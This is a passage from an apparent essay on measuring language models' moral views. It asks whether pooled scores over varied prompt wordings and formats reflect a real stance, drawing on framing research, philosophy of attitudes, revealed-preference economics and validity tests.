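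Shaw and colleagues compare their distractors to the smell of cinnamon rolls and background noise, which have been claimed to alter human moral judgment. The evidence for such effects in humans has weakened. According to the Experimental Philosophy Blog, research on priming, the influence of barely noticed cues on judgment, has had a series of replication failures, while research on framing has held up well. If irrelevant surroundings hardly affect people's moral judgments, models that shift by over 30% are less stable than people in this respect.

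Philosophers usually take framing effects in people to raise doubts about whether moral judgments are reliable, whereas the skeptic takes a model's sensitivity to show that it has no view. If someone gives incompatible judgments under two equivalent descriptions, at least one judgment is wrong. *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* (McDonald, Yin and colleagues, 2019) takes this as evidence that the process behind moral judgments is unreliable, and that people may need further reasons before trusting them. The paper responds to the philosopher May, who argues that framing affects only a minority of moral judgments, and those only slightly. It replies that even effects that small would be a problem. Both sides assume that people have moral beliefs and disagree about whether framing undermines them. By the same reasoning, a model's sensitivity could make its moral views untrustworthy without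 showing that it has none.

### How much change is too much?

Taken literally, the first premise allows no change in answers, and few people would meet that standard. A more plausible version requires only that answers stay mostly the same, so the argument then depends on how much they change.

In Haonan Huang's balanced ratings, sensitivity to wording varies widely between dilemmas. A wording would have to move Claude Sonnet 4.6's rating seven standard deviations from the average to reverse its verdict on the Robin Hood dilemma, but only 0.7 on the dilemma about medicine. If ratings vary normally across wordings, about a quarter of wordings would reverse the medical verdict. The model clearly leans one way on Robin Hood, but on the medical dilemma it resembles the voter who reports a view correctly about three times in four.

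These results also contradict the claim that an average describes *only* the questionnaire. Every dilemma came with the same balanced set of rating prompts, yet each model's scores varied widely between dilemmas, so the differences must come partly from how the model responds to each dilemma. This argument would fail if the prompts varied from one dilemma to the next, as they did in the driverless-car experiment with unevenly placed options.

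There is no general threshold for how much a verdict can acceptably change between wordings. McDonald and colleagues call how much unreliability is acceptable a normative question, because it depends on the harm that errors could do. A researcher who wants to know which of two models is more inclined to break rules might tolerate a quarter of wordings giving the opposite result. A hospital that wants advice on treating a patient should not. But a weak or inconsistent leaning still exists even when the verdict is too unreliable to use, and an average can measure it if the errors cancel.

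Settings outside the prompt raise the same problem. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* tested nine leading models on simulated tasks and found that changing the sampling temperature alone moved the rate of violations by up to 48 percentage points. Averaging over prompts at one temperature would not reveal this variation. A skeptic could fairly ask which temperature shows the model's view, and a researcher who reports only one should explain the choice.

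### Hard cases and biased formats

Even if a model has no view on one question, it may have a view on another. Converse found that the public wavered over federal housing policy but was much more stable in its party loyalties, and that it was more stable on school desegregation than on foreign aid. Models' verdicts flip mostly in ambiguous cases, so a model that gives inconsistent verdicts about who was at fault in a quarrel over caffeinated tea may still answer consistently when asked whether to brake for a pedestrian.

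This defense is circular if "easy" just means "stable". Zaller and Feldman made the same complaint about the idea that some attitudes are more "crystallized" than others, since nobody had explained how to measure crystallization separately from the stability it was meant to explain. Researchers can avoid the circularity by having people classify the cases beforehand, as three annotators did for the easy scenarios in MoralChoice. Most of the 2023 models put most of their probability on the commonsense action in those scenarios, which supports the defense.

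Ambiguity in the scenarios can't explain all of the sensitivity, because distractors also caused some large shifts in unambiguous scenarios. These shifts are clearer evidence against a firm view when they reverse the verdict, which depends on where the model started. If the probability of choosing an action fell by 30 percentage points, a model that started at 95% would still favor that action, but one that started at 70% would not.

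Similarly, a model that shows no stance in one answer format may still have one that another format can detect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to have almost no views when it answered balanced yes/no questions, because it was biased toward the word "no", but its ratings of the same dilemmas showed clear leanings in both directions.

A defender of averaging could abuse this reply by trying formats until one looked stable. Stability is not enough, because a model that rates every item 5 is perfectly stable, yet its ratings reveal nothing about its view. A format deserves trust only if its answers distinguish between dilemmas and agree with answers in another format that has different biases. People also do ask models yes/no questions, and if the word "no" determines the reply, any stance that appears in the ratings has little influence on the advice those people receive.

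### The version that survives

The original argument moves too quickly from instability in some answers to the absence of any view. A narrower argument avoids that mistake:

1. If a model leans one way on a moral question, different balanced sets of fair prompts should usually agree on the direction.
2. For this model and this question, they do not.
3. So an average over one of the sets does not show which way the model leans.

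This version is about individual questions, not about people or models in general. It applies to political answers that became random after a correction for position, and to dilemmas so close that choosing different fair wordings would reverse the result. It does not apply to Sonnet 4.6's verdict on Robin Hood.

The burden of proof also falls on whoever reports the average. A researcher who has used only one format, or an unbalanced set of prompts, has not tested the second premise and cannot rule out that the score came mostly from the questionnaire. A simple check is to divide the prompt variants into two balanced halves that share as little as possible, such as letter choices in one and ratings in the other, and compare the verdicts for each dilemma. In the nurse example, the researcher could say that the model leans toward "report" if both halves favored it. If one half favored reporting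 and the other silence, the researcher could honestly report only the two separate scores, even if they averaged 0.65.

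## What would make an average the model's own view?

Suppose the nurse model passes the two-halves check, with letter choices and ratings both favoring "report". Whether the pooled score is the model's own view still depends on what having a view involves. Philosophers and psychologists have at least four accounts of this, and the score means something different under each.

| Account | What it is to favor reporting | What the pooled score would be | What would refute that reading |
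|---|---|---|---|
| Latent trait | An inner state causes answers that favor reporting | An estimate of that state | Separate causes produce the answers in different formats |
| Dispositional | The model tends to speak, advise and act as someone who favors reporting would | A sample of one part of that pattern | The rest of the pattern does not match |
| Interpretive | Crediting the model with the view predicts its behavior efficiently | Part of a predictive description | A simpler description predicts as well |
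| Constructed preference | The model works out an answer when someone asks | A summary of what these questions produce | Very different ways of asking keep giving the same answer |

### An inner cause or a pattern of behavior?

Much psychological testing relies on the latent-trait account. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) traces the idea of construct validity to psychologists who wanted to test for things that nobody can verify directly, such as personality. One check is whether a test's scores correlate with scores on tests of similar traits and not with scores on tests of different ones. For example, a score for reporting a colleague's errors should correlate more strongly with a score for admitting one's own errors than with a general tendency to say "yes".

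In a language model, such correlations are weaker evidence of a common inner cause, since the model may be reproducing answers to tests in its training data, as *Large Language Model Psychometrics* warns. Researchers could get better evidence by altering the network's internal states. If altering one state changed the model's ratings, letter choices and free-text advice together, the average could be an estimate of that state. If it changed only the letter choices, the average would mix the effects of several causes.

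In *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, Schwitzgebel (2012) calls accounts of this kind "deep" because they identify an attitude with something that underlies behavior and explains it. He imagines a future brain scanner that finds the sentence "giraffes are born six feet tall" stored in Andi's brain. But Andi says that newborn giraffes are about three feet tall, and she is surprised when a zookeeper corrects her. If nothing she says, expects or feels fits the stored sentence, it is hard to see why we should say she believes it.

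His own account is "superficial" in that it treats having an attitude as mainly a matter of having a pattern of tendencies that ordinary people would recognize as typical of it. Someone who values their marriage will say so, but will also put time into resolving tensions and react with alarm if their spouse seems to lose interest. A model that favors reporting errors should likewise do more than choose "report" in a survey. If a nurse asks for help with a shift report that leaves out the wrong dose, the model might bring up the patient's safety. A survey that asks the direct question in a hundred forms measures only one of these tendencies, though very precisely.

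A view can also be partial on this account. The main example in Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* is a person who sincerely says that all races are intellectually equal but is disposed to act as if they were not. It is not quite right to say that this person has the belief, or that they lack it. Moore's *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (2023) rejects the account but identifies its handling of such in-between cases as Schwitzgebel's main argument for it.

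The nurse model's 0.65 does not measure the degree to which the model has the view. A model that chooses "report" 95% of the time in a survey could still help every nurse who wants to hide an error, while one that chooses it 65% of the time could advise reporting in every practical conversation.

The dispositional account gives a reason to cancel out position bias. Tendencies appear only under normal conditions, so a charitable person in a foul mood may interpret a remark uncharitably and still be a charitable person. A bias toward the letter A could be a similar interference. But a bias toward "no" that appears whenever users ask ordinary yes/no questions doesn't count as interference, because it is part of how the model normally behaves.

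Schwitzgebel's patterns include tendencies to feel things, which raises the question of whether models feel anything. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes "wide" versions of dispositionalism, which include such tendencies, from "narrow" ones, which do not. On a narrow version, a model can count as having a view through what it does.

### When does a stance earn its place?

The interpretive account comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose 1991 paper "Real Patterns" connects having a mind with being predictable. Keeling and Street (2026) apply it to language models in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*. As they summarize it, a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than a complete list of the details, and a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them allows efficient, accurate and robust predictions. They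 set aside whether the theory is true and argue only for what would follow from it.

A small calculation shows how a stance could pass or fail this test. Suppose a researcher has verdicts on 100 dilemmas in eight balanced forms, and that a plain list of the 800 verdicts takes 800 bits. Another description states the model's usual verdict on each dilemma, which takes 100 bits, and then specifies the exceptions. If the usual verdict matches a share $p$ of the answers, the total is about

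$$100 + 800\,H(p),$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy in bits. At $p = 0.9$ the total is 475 bits, so the stances shorten the description considerably. Coin flips would match their own majority about 64% of the time, for a total of 856 bits, which is worse than the plain list. The stances start to save space when they match about 71% of the answers.

Moral stances also have to describe the model's verdicts better than rival descriptions do. If the model picked option A 95% of the time, the exceptions to the rule "pick option A" would take only about 229 bits to specify, and moral stances would not be needed to explain its choices.

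Keeling and Street make a similar point with a game of Dungeons & Dragons, in which Roberta plays a Ruthless Queen and Callum plays a bard. We can predict much of the game by treating the Queen as intolerant and quick to snap. But she doesn't have a mind separate from the players', because an explanation with only their two minds is simpler and more robust. A pooled score could likewise predict a model's answers well without being its view, if something simpler explained them. The next two sections cover how well pooled scores predict models' answers to new questions and their behavior.

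### Answers made on demand

The psychologist Paul Slovic and others have argued that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a well-known experiment that illustrates this. Some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others first received the mug and then said whether they would sell it for the same sums. The median value was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. Owning the mug for a few minutes is a poor reason to value it twice as highly, but that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

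There is no more reason to treat the midpoint, $5.12, as the mug's true value to a student than to treat either of the two prices that way. On a constructed-preference account, the same applies to treating the nurse model's average of 0.65 as its view.

An answer that a model constructs when asked need not be arbitrary. The model could consider the patient's interests afresh each time and reach the same conclusion, much as someone can work out a sum without having memorized the answer. If very different questions keep producing the same result, the choice of questions explains little of that result, and the claim that answers are constructed becomes a weaker objection to averaging.

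### Recovering preferences from inconsistent choices

Economists face a practical version of this problem when people's choices depend on how someone presents the options. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show what such choices can reveal under four assumptions:

- The presentation, or *frame*, does not affect which option a person prefers.
- Which frame people see is unrelated to how they would choose.
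- A person who would choose the same option under both frames prefers it.
- If the frame changes people's choices, it changes them all in the same direction.

In their example, 40% of customers let a company use their data when they have to opt in, and 65% do when they have to opt out. The 40% who opt in must be consistent, and so must the 35% who opt out. So 75% of customers are consistent, and $0.40/0.75$, or about 53%, of these prefer to share.

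The same method works for a model if each dilemma takes the place of a customer. Suppose a model answers 100 dilemmas about reporting mistakes at temperature 0. It chooses to report in 90 of them when "report" is option A and in 60 when "report" is option B. The usual pooled score is 75%. Under the four assumptions, the model consistently favors reporting in 60 dilemmas and silence in 10, and the order decides the other 30. Among the consistent dilemmas, the share that favors reporting is

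$$\frac{0.60}{0.60 + (1 - 0.90)} = 0.86.$$

The pooled score is lower because it counts each of the 30 order-dependent dilemmas as half a vote for reporting, which pulls the total toward 50%. Goldin and Reck note that this pull could decide a referendum that needs a supermajority. If a researcher described a model as "strongly in favor of reporting" only when its score was above 80%, the two methods would give different descriptions of the same answers.

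The economists often see each person choose only once, but a researcher can show a model both orders. This reveals which dilemmas the model answers consistently and whether the order always pulls its answers the same way. Suppose that in 10 of the 100 dilemmas the model picks option B in both orders. The totals of 90 and 60 then imply that it consistently favors reporting in 50 dilemmas and silence in none, so the correct share is 100%. The formula's 86% was too close to 50%. Goldin and Reck prove that this always happens when some choosers go against the frame and the formula gives more than 50%.

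The assumption about consistent choosers is harder to check, because it fails if another bias affects both frames. For example, a model biased toward the word "no" could give the same verdict in both printed orders, which would look like a preference.

The method also doesn't settle how to treat the 30 dilemmas in which the order decides the verdict. If the model has a hidden preference in each of them, we know only that it favors reporting in 60% to 90% of the full set. Extending the 86% to every dilemma assumes that the order-dependent ones resemble the rest, but they may well be the close calls in which the argument for silence is strongest. In Goldin and Reck's data on pension plans, employees' preferences were strongly related to how sensitive they were to the default. A researcher could instead hold that the model has no preference in the 30 dilemmas and draw conclusions only about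 the consistent ones.

### Does the recovered preference belong to anyone?

Infante and colleagues object to the wider practice of "purifying" preferences, which means working out what people would have chosen without psychological distortions and treating that as what they really want. They argue that this practice relies on the idea of a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that there is no psychological evidence of such an agent.

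Their example is Joe, who chooses cake or fruit according to which one the cafeteria displays more prominently. To find his true preference, we might ask what he would choose if he had unlimited attention, information, reasoning ability and self-control. This improved Joe, called SuperReasoner, knows everything about the pleasures of cake and the benefits of fruit, but there may be no formula for weighing one against the other. If reason does not settle the question, he can take whichever is displayed more prominently without making a mistake. Even if rationality required him to form a fixed preference, he might have to pick one arbitrarily, and it would be hard to argue that Joe had held that preference all along.

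The objection does not apply to every correction. Infante and colleagues accept that someone who picks the more expensive of two otherwise identical energy tariffs has probably made a mistake, because there is an independent way to check which is cheaper. A close moral dilemma has no independent standard that all sides accept. *The econ within or the econ above* replies that purification need not assume an inner agent if rationality means, roughly, that a person's attitudes fit together, rather than that the person reasons in a certain way. This may remove the implausible psychology, but several sets of preferences can be equally coherent, so coherence alone may not be enough to identify Joe's.

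For a language model, the counterpart of SuperReasoner is a version without position bias. Researchers could try to build one with further training, which nobody can do for Joe. But the training might also change the model's moral answers, and its answers would then be evidence about a different model.

Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest defence of such calculations, which they call *regularisation*. An economist who maps unemployment may have to assign one address to a worker with two homes. This makes the data fit the map without implying that the address is the worker's one true home. A company that must choose a single default answer to the nurse's question could use 0.65 in the same way, without claiming that the model held that position before anyone calculated it.

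### The network, the assistant or the deployment

"The model's view" could also refer to several things. The trained network can write in the voice of many characters. Further training usually gives it a default character, the assistant that users meet. A company can then add a system prompt to create its own version, such as a hospital adviser or a companion app.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues for a still narrower candidate, "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs, which are best understood as virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, lists the other candidates as the model itself, the hardware that runs it, and virtual copies spread across machines. Keeling and Street also separate the character from the network, but locate it in the exchange between the network and the user.

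This matters for averaging because researchers usually put each prompt to the model in a new conversation. If every conversation has its own quasi-agent, then 60 answers to one MoralChoice dilemma resemble a poll of 60 respondents more than 60 measurements of one respondent. The average could still describe what the respondents have in common, since they share the same trained weights and start without memories of one another. But it would describe the kind of respondent the network produces, and an individual respondent could reach a different view over a long conversation.

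The view of the network as a whole is harder to define. A network can argue for reporting as one character and for silence as another, but Schwitzgebel stresses that a capacity is different from a tendency, and attitudes often require a tendency. An average over every character the network could play would depend on how often the researcher asked for each, so it would be a poor candidate for the network's own position.

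System prompts can shift a model's verdicts a good deal. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* reports on Philosophy Bench, a set of 100 ethical dilemmas from everyday settings. Researchers used system prompts to tell models to favor either duties or outcomes. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its ethical leaning the most. Across the model families, telling a model to favor duties had a stronger effect than telling it to favor outcomes.

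Suppose the default assistant chooses "report" with probability 0.65, a hospital adviser whose instructions stress patient safety with probability 0.95, and a companion app whose instructions stress loyalty with probability 0.35. The average is 0.65, which doesn't match the advice that users of the hospital adviser or the companion app would get. When we average over paraphrases, we assume that the differences are errors in measuring one position, but here the companies that wrote the instructions wanted the differences.

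Goldin and Reck make the same distinction in their assumption about frames. If a person chooses hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer, the season is not a frame, because it affects what the person wants. A system prompt that tells a model to put loyalty first is like the season. One that only asks for short replies is more like a frame. A researcher could reasonably average over the second kind of prompt, but should keep scores separate for deployments with different moral instructions.

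Even the default assistant's view may not be its own in every sense. *Governing AI through character* argues that Anthropic's judgments often enter at an earlier stage, through its choice of principles, prompts, labels and thresholds. Claude could still have a view, since people also get many of their values from others, but a stable pooled score could be good evidence of what a company trained the model to say.

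### Testing answers that have no key

Whichever respondent researchers have in mind, they need a way to judge its answers without knowing the correct ones. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, borrow one from *stated-preference economics*, which uses surveys to value things that nobody sells, such as clean rivers. Economists in that field have no market price to check the answers against, so they rely on several kinds of validity:

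- *Content validity* is whether the survey describes the choice clearly and asks what it claims to ask. For a model, researchers also have to consider whether it is recalling a published test.
- *Construct validity* has two parts. Answers should change with the things that theory says matter (theoretical validity), and different measures of the same thing should agree (convergent validity).
- *Criterion validity* is whether answers match a measure closer to the truth, such as real payments. For a model, the nearest equivalent is whether it acts as it says it would.

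Alexander and Kling gave six models a published survey about water quality. Each model had to advise a household on whether to vote for a cleanup that would cost it a yearly tax for five years. Each model answered ten times for every combination of nine cleanup plans, ten tax levels from $20 to $3,000 and three household incomes, giving 16,200 votes in total. The models acted as advisers because a person who would pay less for a larger benefit may have limited attention, but an adviser who recommends doing so has made an error.

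The most basic prediction is that support for a plan should fall as its cost rises. At an income of $75,000 and a price of $3,000 a year, Claude Haiku 4.5 still voted "yes" on the local and non-local watershed plans every time, and GPT-4o mini did so 87% of the time. Support from Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra fell to 0% and 8%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o were less likely to support cleaning a distant watershed as the price rose, but supported cleaning the household's own at almost any price.

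Another prediction is that a model will value cleaning a whole region at least as much as cleaning the local watershed inside it. Sonnet 5 and Terra passed every comparison that could be scored. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o together failed five of eight, though only one failure was statistically significant under a different method of estimating the values.

The models did less well on convergent validity. In an earlier round, Alexander and Kling had asked the four older models for the most a household should pay. Haiku's median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650, although it always voted for paying $3,000 in the watershed tests. Its answers were 2.8 times as high when it was allowed to reason before naming a figure. The newest models, Sonnet 5 and Terra, did not take part in that round, but their implied values were about four and six times the average for people, respectively.

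The answer format may have caused some of the failures. The prompt always listed "No" before "Yes", and Alexander and Kling acknowledge that a bias toward "yes" could explain why some models ignored the price. A flip pair could test for this bias, and Alexander and Kling plan to swap the order of the answers.

They also warn that passing shows that a model's answers are coherent, but not that they are correct. Terra and Sonnet 5 could both pass while recommending values that differ from each other and from people's. A model might pass by using a simple rule, such as taking a fixed share of income and reducing it with distance. On a dispositional account, reliably following that rule could be part of valuing clean water in a certain way. On a latent-trait account, it would matter whether the answers came from the rule or from some more general concern for rivers.

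The approach can be applied to moral surveys, but the predictions are harder to agree on. Nearly everyone accepts that a higher price is a reason against buying something, but people disagree about whether loyalty to a colleague is a reason to stay silent. A test that penalized a model for responding to loyalty would therefore build in a moral view. Researchers could start with less controversial predictions, for example that the nurse has more reason to report an error as the danger to patients grows.

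### Giving the right verdict for the right reasons

In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Haas and colleagues set a higher standard than coherence. They distinguish moral performance, or giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, or giving those answers on the basis of morally relevant considerations (as reported in UAB Reporter, 2026). A pooled score measures only the model's answers, so even a perfectly reliable score cannot establish competence. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, raises a similar concern that existing evaluations may not adequately assess moral reasoning.

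Haas and colleagues recommend new cases to keep models from recalling familiar answers, such as one involving artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. They also recommend repeating each case with different wordings and formats, and varying many details, both morally relevant and irrelevant. For example, lying to a spouse may be acceptable if it protects a surprise party, but the day of the week makes no difference.

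Competence is a stricter requirement than having a view. A person who thinks nurses should never report senior colleagues, because rank deserves protection, has a moral view and a bad reason for it. A model could likewise have a stable stance that rests on the wrong considerations. Its answers could also depend on all the right considerations in a hospital dilemma and on the wrong ones in a family quarrel, so a test in one area would not establish competence in another.

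Averaging is still useful because it makes the effects of the details easier to see. Suppose that, over a balanced set of forms, the nurse model's score for reporting rises from 0.65 to 0.90 when the overdose is ten times larger, but changes by only 0.01 when the day of the week is different. That would be some evidence that the danger to the patient affects its verdict. If the day of the week changed the score as much as the overdose did, the original 0.65 could be repeatable and still be no evidence that the model cares about patient safety.

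## Do pooled scores predict answers to new questions?

If the nurse model's pooled score of 0.65 estimates a stance, it should help predict answers to questions that weren't used to compute it. Prediction gets harder the more a new question differs from the old ones.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Only the pairing | The survey compared reporting with silence, and silence with confronting the colleague. Does it predict the choice between reporting and confronting? |
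| The format | Does a model that picks "report" from two options also rate reporting higher, or recommend it in free text? |
| The case | Does the model still favor reporting when the overdose is larger, or when a pharmacist made the error? |
| The freedom to answer | What does the model write when a nurse describes the situation and asks for help? |

### Unseen pairs in the same format

Most studies test only whether pooled scores predict held-out choices between new pairs of the same outcomes. Utilities fitted to answers from both orders of the options predict these choices well, and mixtures of rankings often predict them better. In Mazeika and colleagues' survey, the largest models produced cycles (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) in fewer than 1% of randomly sampled sets of three outcomes.

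These results show that the choices within one survey fit together. They are weak evidence about any other format. Suppose that the fitted utility of outcome $i$ is

$$u_i = v_i + f_i,$$

where $v_i$ would appear in any fair format and $f_i$ comes from this one, such as an attraction to outcomes described in few words. Held-out pairs share both parts, so the utilities could predict them perfectly even if $v_i$ were zero for every outcome. Now suppose that a second format replaces $f_i$ with an independent error of the same size. If $v$ and $f$ vary equally and follow normal curves, the two sets of utilities have a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$, and the chance that a pair of outcomes keeps its order is

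$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi} = 0.67.$$

A fit that predicted every unseen choice in its own format would therefore get a third of the choices wrong in the other.

The fit assigns scores only to outcomes in the survey. To predict the model's choice about a new outcome, a researcher has to know which features of the surveyed outcomes the model was responding to.

### The same dilemma in a new format

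Haonan Huang's balanced tests, which asked about the same dilemmas in several formats, give the most encouraging results. Across the 21 model configurations with free-text answers, the correlation between those answers and the graded ratings ranged from 0.77 to 0.94, with a median of 0.87. If both scores followed normal curves centered on zero, a correlation of 0.87 would mean that they favored the same course of action in about 84% of dilemmas, so the ratings could still mispredict the free-text answer in about one dilemma in six.

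Changing the question while keeping yes/no answers had a similar effect. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* compares stance scores from "approve" and "oppose" questions with scores from questions about opposite courses of action, such as leaving and staying. The correlations were 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.79 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.82 for GPT-5.6 Luna, all without reasoning. These figures are imprecise because they come from only 18 dilemmas, and the 95% interval for Sonnet 4.5 runs from 0.18 to 0.93. Sonnet's strong bias toward "no" left its stance scores little room to vary, so small disturbances could easily change their order.

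### A blind prediction for ten new dilemmas

The supplement to Haonan Huang's paper also describes a prediction about ten new dilemmas, five in the style of published ones and five about AI, on topics such as parole and transplants. Claude Haiku 4.5, without reasoning, gave 17,680 answers to the full set of questions about them.

Huang first processed only the ratings, which gave the model's stance on each new dilemma. Huang then predicted how far the word "no" and the printed position would shift the yes/no answers, using these stances and the susceptibility and decisiveness fitted on the original dilemmas. Huang saved the predictions before processing those answers, though the only evidence for this order is the study's own records.

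| Average bias | Original dilemmas | Predicted for the new ones | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | −0.40 | −0.44 | −0.49 |
| Position | −0.33 | −0.37 | −0.32 |

The fitted formula's predictions for the word bias and the position bias were each off by about 0.05. Assuming that the old averages would repeat would have given an error of 0.085 for the word bias and 0.014 for the position bias. The formula therefore improved the prediction of the word bias but worsened that of the position bias.

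The formula predicted biases poorly on individual dilemmas, where the correlation between predicted and observed biases was 0.20 for the word and 0.39 for the position. For example, the model's stances on two dilemmas were nearly the same (+0.48 and +0.53), so the formula predicted similar word biases (−0.37 and −0.35), but the observed biases were −0.67 and −0.17. The predicted and observed averages were close partly because errors like these canceled out.

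This prediction concerned how the question format shifts the model's answers, and it required fresh ratings of every new dilemma. It did not test whether the model's stances on old dilemmas predict its stances on new ones. A researcher who knows how strongly Haiku leans toward "no" could correct its average answer in a new survey, but should not expect to correct its answer to one nurse's question.

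### Improving an outcome step by step

A model that prefers outcome A to outcome B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used this principle to test new cases in *Incoherent Values?*. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and identified the feature that made each one more or less worth choosing. Claude Opus 4.6 then varied that feature to write three worse versions of each outcome and three better ones. With the original in the middle, these form a seven-step ladder from worst to best. If the feature is bad, such as debt or the depth of a recession, the top step is the mildest version.

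The test depends on the steps being in the right order, so the researchers had GPT-5.5 check them. They kept a ladder only if GPT-5.5 preferred the higher step in at least 95% of direct comparisons and put the seven shuffled steps in exactly the intended order. They also dropped ladders in which it found strong fault with four or more of the six increases. This left 100 of the 146 ladders.

The researchers compared each step with the same 30 statements. They asked about each pair 20 times at temperature 0, ten times in each order, and pooled the answers. Each ladder has a curve of seven pooled scores for each comparison statement, which makes 3,000 curves per model. A curve passes if it never falls. For example, the scores 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.48, 0.75 and 0.90 fail because the fifth is lower than the fourth.

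Every score averages over both orders, so a constant pull toward A cannot explain the dips. Even with such a pull, the better outcome would do at least as well as the worse one in each order, and therefore also in the average.

The table gives results for the six models tested both with and without reasoning. The last two columns show the percentage of curves with a statistically significant trend along the ladder.

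| Model | Never falls, no reasoning | Never falls, reasoning | Trend, no reasoning | Trend, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3 | 58.2 | 86.1 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1 | 74.3 | 82.3 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 | 77.2 | 66.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 | 89.6 | 74.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 | 63.5 | 58.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 | 79.1 | 75.8 |

In the GPT-5.4 family, between 25% and 74% of curves passed, and reasoning raised the rate by 17 to 33 percentage points. GLM-4.5, however, did worse with reasoning. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini passed more often than the full GPT-5.4, both with and without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models' values are, and that coherence does not simply grow with capability.

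The pass mark is strict because a curve passes only if all six increases are right. A model that got each increase right 95% of the time, independently, would pass only 74% of curves ($0.95^6$), the same as the best result in the GPT-5.4 family. By the same arithmetic, GPT-5.4 nano's 25% corresponds to about 80% per increase. The lowest score in the study, 10.1%, is from a version of GLM-4.5 without chat training. The researchers read that model's choices from its probabilities, so even the smallest dip counted against it, whereas pooled counts out of 20 can easily tie and hide a small dip.

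The test is also lenient because a flat curve passes. A model that always answered A would score 0.5 at every step and pass every time. Ajayi and colleagues note that Opus 4.6's average curve is strikingly flat. With reasoning, 80.1% of its curves never fell but only 58.0% had a significant trend, so at least 22% passed without one. Many of these may be contests that one side wins at every step. Reasoning made significant trends rarer in all six models, so some of its apparent benefit may come from producing more flat curves.

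### What the held-out test missed

The same data show that predicting unseen pairs well guarantees little. Ajayi and colleagues fitted a formula to 80% of the pairs on each ladder and used it to predict the other 20%. The formula has one slope for the step number and a separate term for each comparison statement. To test it, they compared randomly chosen answers that favored the ladder's outcome with randomly chosen answers that favored the comparison. On average, the formula gave the first kind a higher probability of favoring the ladder's outcome in 91.8% of these comparisons, against 66.4% when they shuffled the step numbers.

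By this measure the choices are highly predictable, but on average only 59.5% of curves never fell. A formula can predict choices well by separating the top steps from the bottom ones, even if neighboring steps are often in the wrong order. For the GLM-4.5 version without chat training, the step number improved predictions on 99% of ladders, but only one curve in ten passed.

When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the higher, better one 97.3% of the time on average. GPT-5.4 without reasoning did so 99.0% of the time, but only 41.3% of its curves passed. So it could pick the fifth step over the fourth, yet pick the fourth over some other outcome more often than it picked the fifth over that same outcome.

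It is less certain that this makes the underlying values incoherent. Each step was worded only one way, and the pooling covered only the order of the options. If one sentence was less appealing than its neighbors, the curve could dip there even though the model valued the outcome more. Averaging over several paraphrases of each step would show how many dips remain. The forced choice may also cause dips, because a model with a preferential gap between two outcomes has to pick one arbitrarily, and its pick could change from step to step without contradicting any preference.

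The researchers argue that the dips are not just noise, because noise would affect all topics equally. With reasoning, 89% of curves about life and species passed, but only 43% of those about religion and 39% of those about personal freedom. They suggest that models may be reproducing real disagreements in their training data. But noise causes more dips when two options are close, and closeness can vary by topic. The evidence is also limited, because the final set has one ladder about religion, three about personal freedom and four about life and species. More than half of the 100 ladders concern US politics, the US economy or personal finances, so the study is a better guide to preferences in general than to moral verdicts.

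A moral survey could use the same design. A researcher could write seven versions of the nurse's case, from a harmless slip to a nearly fatal overdose, and compare reporting with a fixed list of competing considerations, such as a promise to the colleague. If the pooled score for reporting rose with the danger, that pattern would support predictions about cases that fall between the tested versions.

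### From abstract values to concrete dilemmas

Many surveys ask about values in the abstract, in the hope of predicting choices in particular situations. Those situations differ from the survey questions in both format and case. Mahajan and colleagues tested this kind of prediction with 16 values drawn from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. They ranked each model's values once from direct comparisons between values and again from its choices in 3,000 dilemmas about AI, then correlated the two rankings. The three versions of the test differed in where the 24 models could answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends".

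| Neutral answers allowed | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | Varied widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| For abstract values only | Markedly higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| For abstract values and in the dilemmas | Near zero or negative for many models |

The researchers left neutral answers out of the rankings. For the abstract values, this presumably removed mostly noise, but in the dilemmas it removed too much, because some small Mistral models gave neutral answers in nearly all of them. The few remaining choices make a noisy ranking and may come from unusual dilemmas, so a correlation near zero is poor evidence that a model acts against the values it endorses. But it does limit what the 0.7 can be used for. The abstract ranking helps to predict which side a model takes only when it must take one, and a nurse who asks for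 advice usually leaves the model free to answer that it depends.

The correlation for any single model is imprecise. With 16 values, a correlation of 0.7 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.9, so the pattern across many models is more convincing than Llama's figures. Conclusions about that pattern also depend on the protocol. Among the 16 models with a published capability score, the more capable ones had better-matched rankings when only the abstract questions allowed neutral answers (a correlation of 0.58). The other two versions of the protocol showed no significant relationship.

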